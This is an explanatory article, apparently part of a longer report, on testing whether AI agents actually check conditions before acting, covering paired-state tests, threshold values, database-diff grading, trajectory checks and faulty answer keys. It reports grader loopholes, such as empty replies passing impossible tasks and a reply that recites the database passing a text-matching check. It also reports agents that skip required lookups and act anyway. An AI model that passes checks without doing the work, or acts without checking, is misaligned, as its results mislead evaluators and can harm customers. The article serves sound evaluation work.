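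A gate can't enforce a condition it doesn't contain, even a decidable one. *Think Before You Act* examined a sample of 101 incorrect calls and found that 42 violated none of the system's checks, because the checks covered the company's policy and not the customer's request. A bank's gate would have the same problem with "pay the smaller of 15% of the balance or 15% of the loan". If the right payment is 195, the bank's policy would presumably also permit 324. To catch the mistake, the gate would need the customer's rule, which a model would first have to translate correctly from the request.

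## How can a test show that the agent used the state?

The best evidence that an agent used the state comes from running the same instruction in two states that call for different actions and giving credit only if the agent gets both right. A single correct result is much weaker evidence because an agent that never checks the condition will still be right whenever its usual action is the correct one.

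Suppose a test has 100 tasks of the form "if X, do Y", and X is true in 80 of them. An agent that always does Y scores 80%. If the tester instead runs each task once with X true and once with X false, and passes the task only if both runs are right, that agent scores 0%, as does an agent that never acts.

The paired score also better reflects how often an agent checks. Suppose an agent checks the condition with probability q, always reads it correctly, and does Y whenever it doesn't check. On the original test it scores 0.8 + 0.2q, so an agent that checks half the time gets 90%. On the paired test it always passes the version with X true and passes the other version with probability q, so its score is q, and the same agent gets 50%. An agent that acts with probability p, whatever the state, passes a pair with probability p(1 − p). Random guessing can therefore score up to 25%, at p = 0.5,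 which is the same limit as in AgentAbstain, while a fixed habit scores zero.

The two versions of the task should have the same wording and differ only in the value that decides the condition. If a customer says "I booked this morning" in both versions, but this is true in only one, an agent that takes the customer's word will fail the other version. If the statement were true in both, the agent could pass without looking anything up.

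Some conditions need more than two versions. For SafeActBench's balanced test of verdicts, Lin and colleagues made three versions of each task, one for each correct answer (allow, block or defer). An agent that always allows the action scores 33.3% if each version counts separately, and would score 0% if it had to get all three versions of a task right.

### What an agent can score without looking

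Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returns empty replies passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, while an agent based on GPT-4o passes 35%. The tasks that the empty-reply agent passes are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules don't allow it, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. In retail, only 6% of the tasks are impossible.

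GPT-4o may have looked up the rules and refused correctly in many of those tasks, but its total score can't show this. Reporting scores separately for possible and impossible tasks would help, as would pairing each impossible task with a version in which the change is allowed.

The grading had a second loophole. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the grader searched the agent's reply for certain text from the database, so an agent could pass these tasks by reciting the whole database.

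A tester can find such problems by running a few trivial agents before any real ones. For state-dependent instructions, useful trivial agents include one that never acts, one that always acts, and one that always takes the first amount named. An agent that combined the last two behaviors would pass the published conditional and comparative turns of the bank ledger test. Any task that a trivial agent passes needs to be paired with a task that the same agent fails.

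### Choosing the values

For a condition such as "if the number of users grew by more than 10%, create a task", the most informative growth rates to test are just below, at and just above 10%. The table shows what agents with different faults would do.

| Agent | 9.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Nothing | Nothing | Act | Act |
| Treats "more than" as "at least" | Nothing | Act | Act | Act |
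| Rounds to a whole percentage first | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Act |
| Compares 0.15 with 10 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Always acts | Act | Act | Act | Act |

A test with only 5% and 15% would miss the first two faults. The 15% case is still useful, because it separates an agent that rounds from one that never acts.

The tester's code can also go wrong at the threshold. If the number of users rises from 1,000 to 1,100, Python evaluates `1100/1000 - 1 > 0.1` as true, because it stores 1.1 as a slightly larger number, but it evaluates `(1100 - 1000)/1000 > 0.1` as false. The tester can avoid the problem by using whole numbers and checking whether ten times the increase is more than the starting number. Here both are 1,000, so the result is false.

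For a comparative instruction, each likely mistake should lead to a different wrong answer. For example, the instruction might be "pay the smaller of 15% of the balance or 15% of the loan". The agent read a balance of 1,200 earlier in the conversation, but a deposit of 800 has since raised it to 2,000.

| Loan | Correct payment | Takes the larger amount | Uses the old balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 300 | 390 | 180 |
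| 1,600 | 240 | 300 | 180 |

The payment now shows which mistake the agent probably made. Both rows are necessary because two mistakes can cancel out. An agent that uses the old balance and also takes the larger amount pays the correct amount, 240, in the second row, but the wrong amount, 390, in the first.

The tester should also swap the order of the two amounts in the instruction. If the balance comes first, an agent that always picks the first amount pays 300 in both rows, so in the second row it pays the same as an agent that picks the larger amount. If the loan comes first, the agent that always picks the first amount pays 240 in the second row, while the agent that picks the larger amount still pays 300.

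### Checking everything that changed

An agent can make the right payment and also change something it shouldn't. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tests for this with 224 tasks in copies of the workplace services Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The software saves every table in the database before and after the agent works, then lists each record that the agent added, deleted or modified. Each task comes with a list of required changes and a list of fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. If the agent makes any other change, it scores zero for the task, even if it made all the required ones.

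This comparison works well when the agent should do nothing. If the condition is false and the instruction has no "otherwise", the list of required changes is empty and any change counts as a failure. But the comparison can miss a change that the agent later reverses, such as upgrading an account and then downgrading it. It also misses actions that the software refused, such as the $5 million transfer in AgentAbstain.

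In one of the published tasks, a pass doesn't show that the agent checked the condition. The agent has to find two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled copy and read the other. If that copy mentions "Argentina", the agent should add the tag "Latin_America". The grader checks the deletion and the tag. The file will almost certainly mention Argentina, so an agent could add the tag without opening the file and still pass. A second version, with a file that never mentions the country, would catch this because the tag would then be an unexpected change.

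### Checking what the agent read

Trajectory grading can catch a skipped check even when the final state is right. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, looked for such cases in a corrected version of τ²-bench's airline tasks. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model turns the airline's written policy into code that checks each kind of change. For a cancellation, the code looks up the booking and checks when the customer made it.
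2. For every change in a recorded run, the detector runs this code with the agent's arguments.
3. When the code looks something up, the detector searches the earlier part of the run for the same lookup, or for another that returned the same information.
4. If it finds none and the final state is correct, the run counts as a near miss.

Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models four times on each of 50 tasks. Near misses made up 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed the database. GPT-5-chat had the highest rate, with 17 near misses in 98 runs. The run totals appear to include runs that ended in the wrong state, so the rate among successful runs would be higher. The agents most often failed to check a flight's status before moving a customer onto it.

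In one example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation made "this morning", and the agent cancels it without looking up the date. The customer is telling the truth, so the result is correct. In another, a customer booking a clinic appointment mentions being a Gold member, which affects the price. Nearly all agents worked out the price without checking the membership, so a customer could get a discount by lying.

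The detector can make mistakes too. A human annotator found near misses in 7% of the runs by two of the models. A detector written by GPT-5.1-Codex flagged them in 17% and 20%, and most of its reports were false alarms. One written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the annotations perfectly, so Rabinovich and colleagues used it for their main results. That match is limited evidence of the detector's accuracy, because it involves only about 28 near misses, one of the researchers made the annotations, and the team used the same data to choose the detector.

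A lookup in the record shows only that the agent received the value. In AgentAbstain, most agents that carried on when they should have stopped had already received a tool result showing the problem. The table compares the three methods for agents with different faults, or none.

| Agent | One run, final state | Record of lookups | Paired states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without looking and is right by luck | Passes | Fails | Fails |
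| Reads both amounts but always pays the first one named | Passes if the first is right | Passes | Fails |
| Finds the value in a way the grader doesn't recognize | Passes | Fails unfairly | Passes |

Paired states are clearly better here, but the tester has to be able to change the environment and run the agent again. A company examining what its agent did with real customers usually can't do this, so it may have only the record as evidence.

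### When the record is a poor guide

The main objection to trajectory grading is that it can penalize an agent for a harmless shortcut. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a system that searches the records of τ²-bench runs for broken rules. Among runs with a perfect score, it flagged an agent for writing "$248 + $259 = $507" without using the calculator tool, which the policy required, even though the sum is right. Of 723 violations in runs by Claude, 449 were messages that combined text for the customer with a tool call. These agents broke rules they were given, but neither kind of violation shows whether they used the state.

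The measured violation rate therefore depends heavily on what testers count as a violation. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, concluded that 27% to 78% of successful τ-bench runs contained a hidden violation, far above the rates in *Near-Miss*, but they also counted false statements about policy and failures to respect the customer's preferences. GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. These figures are useful to a company that cares about the whole conversation, but they greatly overstate how often agents skip a check.

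A skipped check may not matter if the tool makes the same check. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that, in successful runs by an ordinary agent, 25.4% of changes in the airline tasks and 47.6% in retail lacked at least one required lookup. A retail tool can reject a forbidden cancellation, and an agent that reads the error learns what it needed to know. Reddy and colleagues point out that an airline tool may carry out such a cancellation, so skipping the lookup is riskier in the airline tasks, even though it happened less often there.

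Testers can reduce unfair failures by testing the grader. Lin and colleagues took recorded runs from SafeActBench and replaced some of the evidence with an equivalent, such as the same fact from another tool or from several observations combined. At first, their grader rejected four valid runs because it handled dates incorrectly. After the fix, it accepted all 175 valid alternatives and still rejected all 50 runs with outdated evidence or evidence about the wrong person or object. They fixed the mistake before the final evaluation, so it didn't affect the published scores.

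### When the answer key is wrong

Final-state grading depends on a correct answer key, and conditions make mistakes in the key more likely. Styles and Miller found several when they revised WorkBench:

- Some tasks always displayed "more than" in the instruction, although the code sometimes computed the answer for "less than".
- The key for a task about the person with the "fewest overdue tasks" left out everyone who had none. If Ana has three overdue tasks, Ben has one and Carla has none, the right answer is Carla, but this key would give Ben.
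- In tasks about the last few days, the key used a cutoff that was one day off.
- One task was to move a meeting back by two hours, under a rule that no meeting may end after 6 p.m. The key moved the meeting so that it ended at 6:30 p.m., and an agent that correctly refused got no credit.

Styles and Miller changed the wording or the answer key of 56 of the 690 tasks. Counting other fixes that affect whether a correct attempt passes, they changed about 14% of the benchmark.

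Paired states help expose a reversed condition. If the instruction says "more than" and the key uses "less than", an agent that follows the instruction fails both versions, each time doing the opposite of what the key requires. In a single run, this would look like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic similarly advises testers to suspect the task when a strong model fails it every time, and to write a reference solution that passes.

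The error in the answer for "fewest overdue tasks" is harder to spot, because an agent that writes code could make the same mistake. If the agent counts the overdue tasks on the board by person, Carla never appears in its list because she has none, and it chooses Ben. The faulty key would mark this as correct. A reference solution written the same way would also pass, so it is safer to work out a few answers by hand, including one where the right person has a count of zero.

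An answer key can also omit a good answer that its author didn't think of. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result.

### Vague conditions

Sometimes the key is debatable rather than wrong. In the WorkBench task about Dmitri, the agent failed because it counted tasks due that day as overdue. The key uses a stricter definition, but the user might well have wanted the meeting. It was for the next day, when any of those tasks Dmitri hadn't finished would be overdue.

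Anthropic's advice is that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an agent passed. A tester who finds that they don't has three options:

- Define the term, for example by changing "overdue" to "due before today".
- Choose values that avoid the dispute, such as a task that was due last week and one that is due next week.
- Accept either action in the disputed case.

A value exactly at the threshold makes a good test only when the instruction's wording makes the correct action clear. "More than 10%" excludes 10.0%, so an agent that acts when the value is 10.0% has made a mistake. But an agent that treats a task due today as overdue may just be using a different convention.

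If the tester accepts either action in a case, that case can no longer show whether the agent checked the state. The tester still needs a clear pair of states, one in which Dmitri has a task from last week and one in which he has none.

### Repeated runs

An agent may check a condition in one run and skip it in the next. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent passes a task in all k runs. GPT-4o passed fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks on average, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

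Comparing a few such measures shows how the failures are spread across tasks. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 passed 79% of retail runs. It passed 58% of the tasks in all four runs and 92% at least once, so it had mixed results on 34% and never passed 8%. With an independent 79% chance of success on every run of every task, it would have passed only 39% of the tasks in all four runs (0.79⁴ ≈ 0.39) and nearly all of them at least once. A single run can't show which tasks GPT-5 always passes and which it passes only sometimes.

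Rare lapses take many runs to find. If an agent skips a check one time in ten and acts anyway, a single run with the condition false has a 10% chance of exposing the lapse. It takes 22 runs to raise the chance to 90% (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). Even after 30 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 10%.

The tester has to reset the environment before every run, because a payment in the first run would change the correct amount in the second. It also makes sense to use most of the extra runs for the version that the agent's usual habit would get wrong. If the agent tends to act, that is the version where the condition is false, because when the condition is true the agent would pass whether or not it checked.
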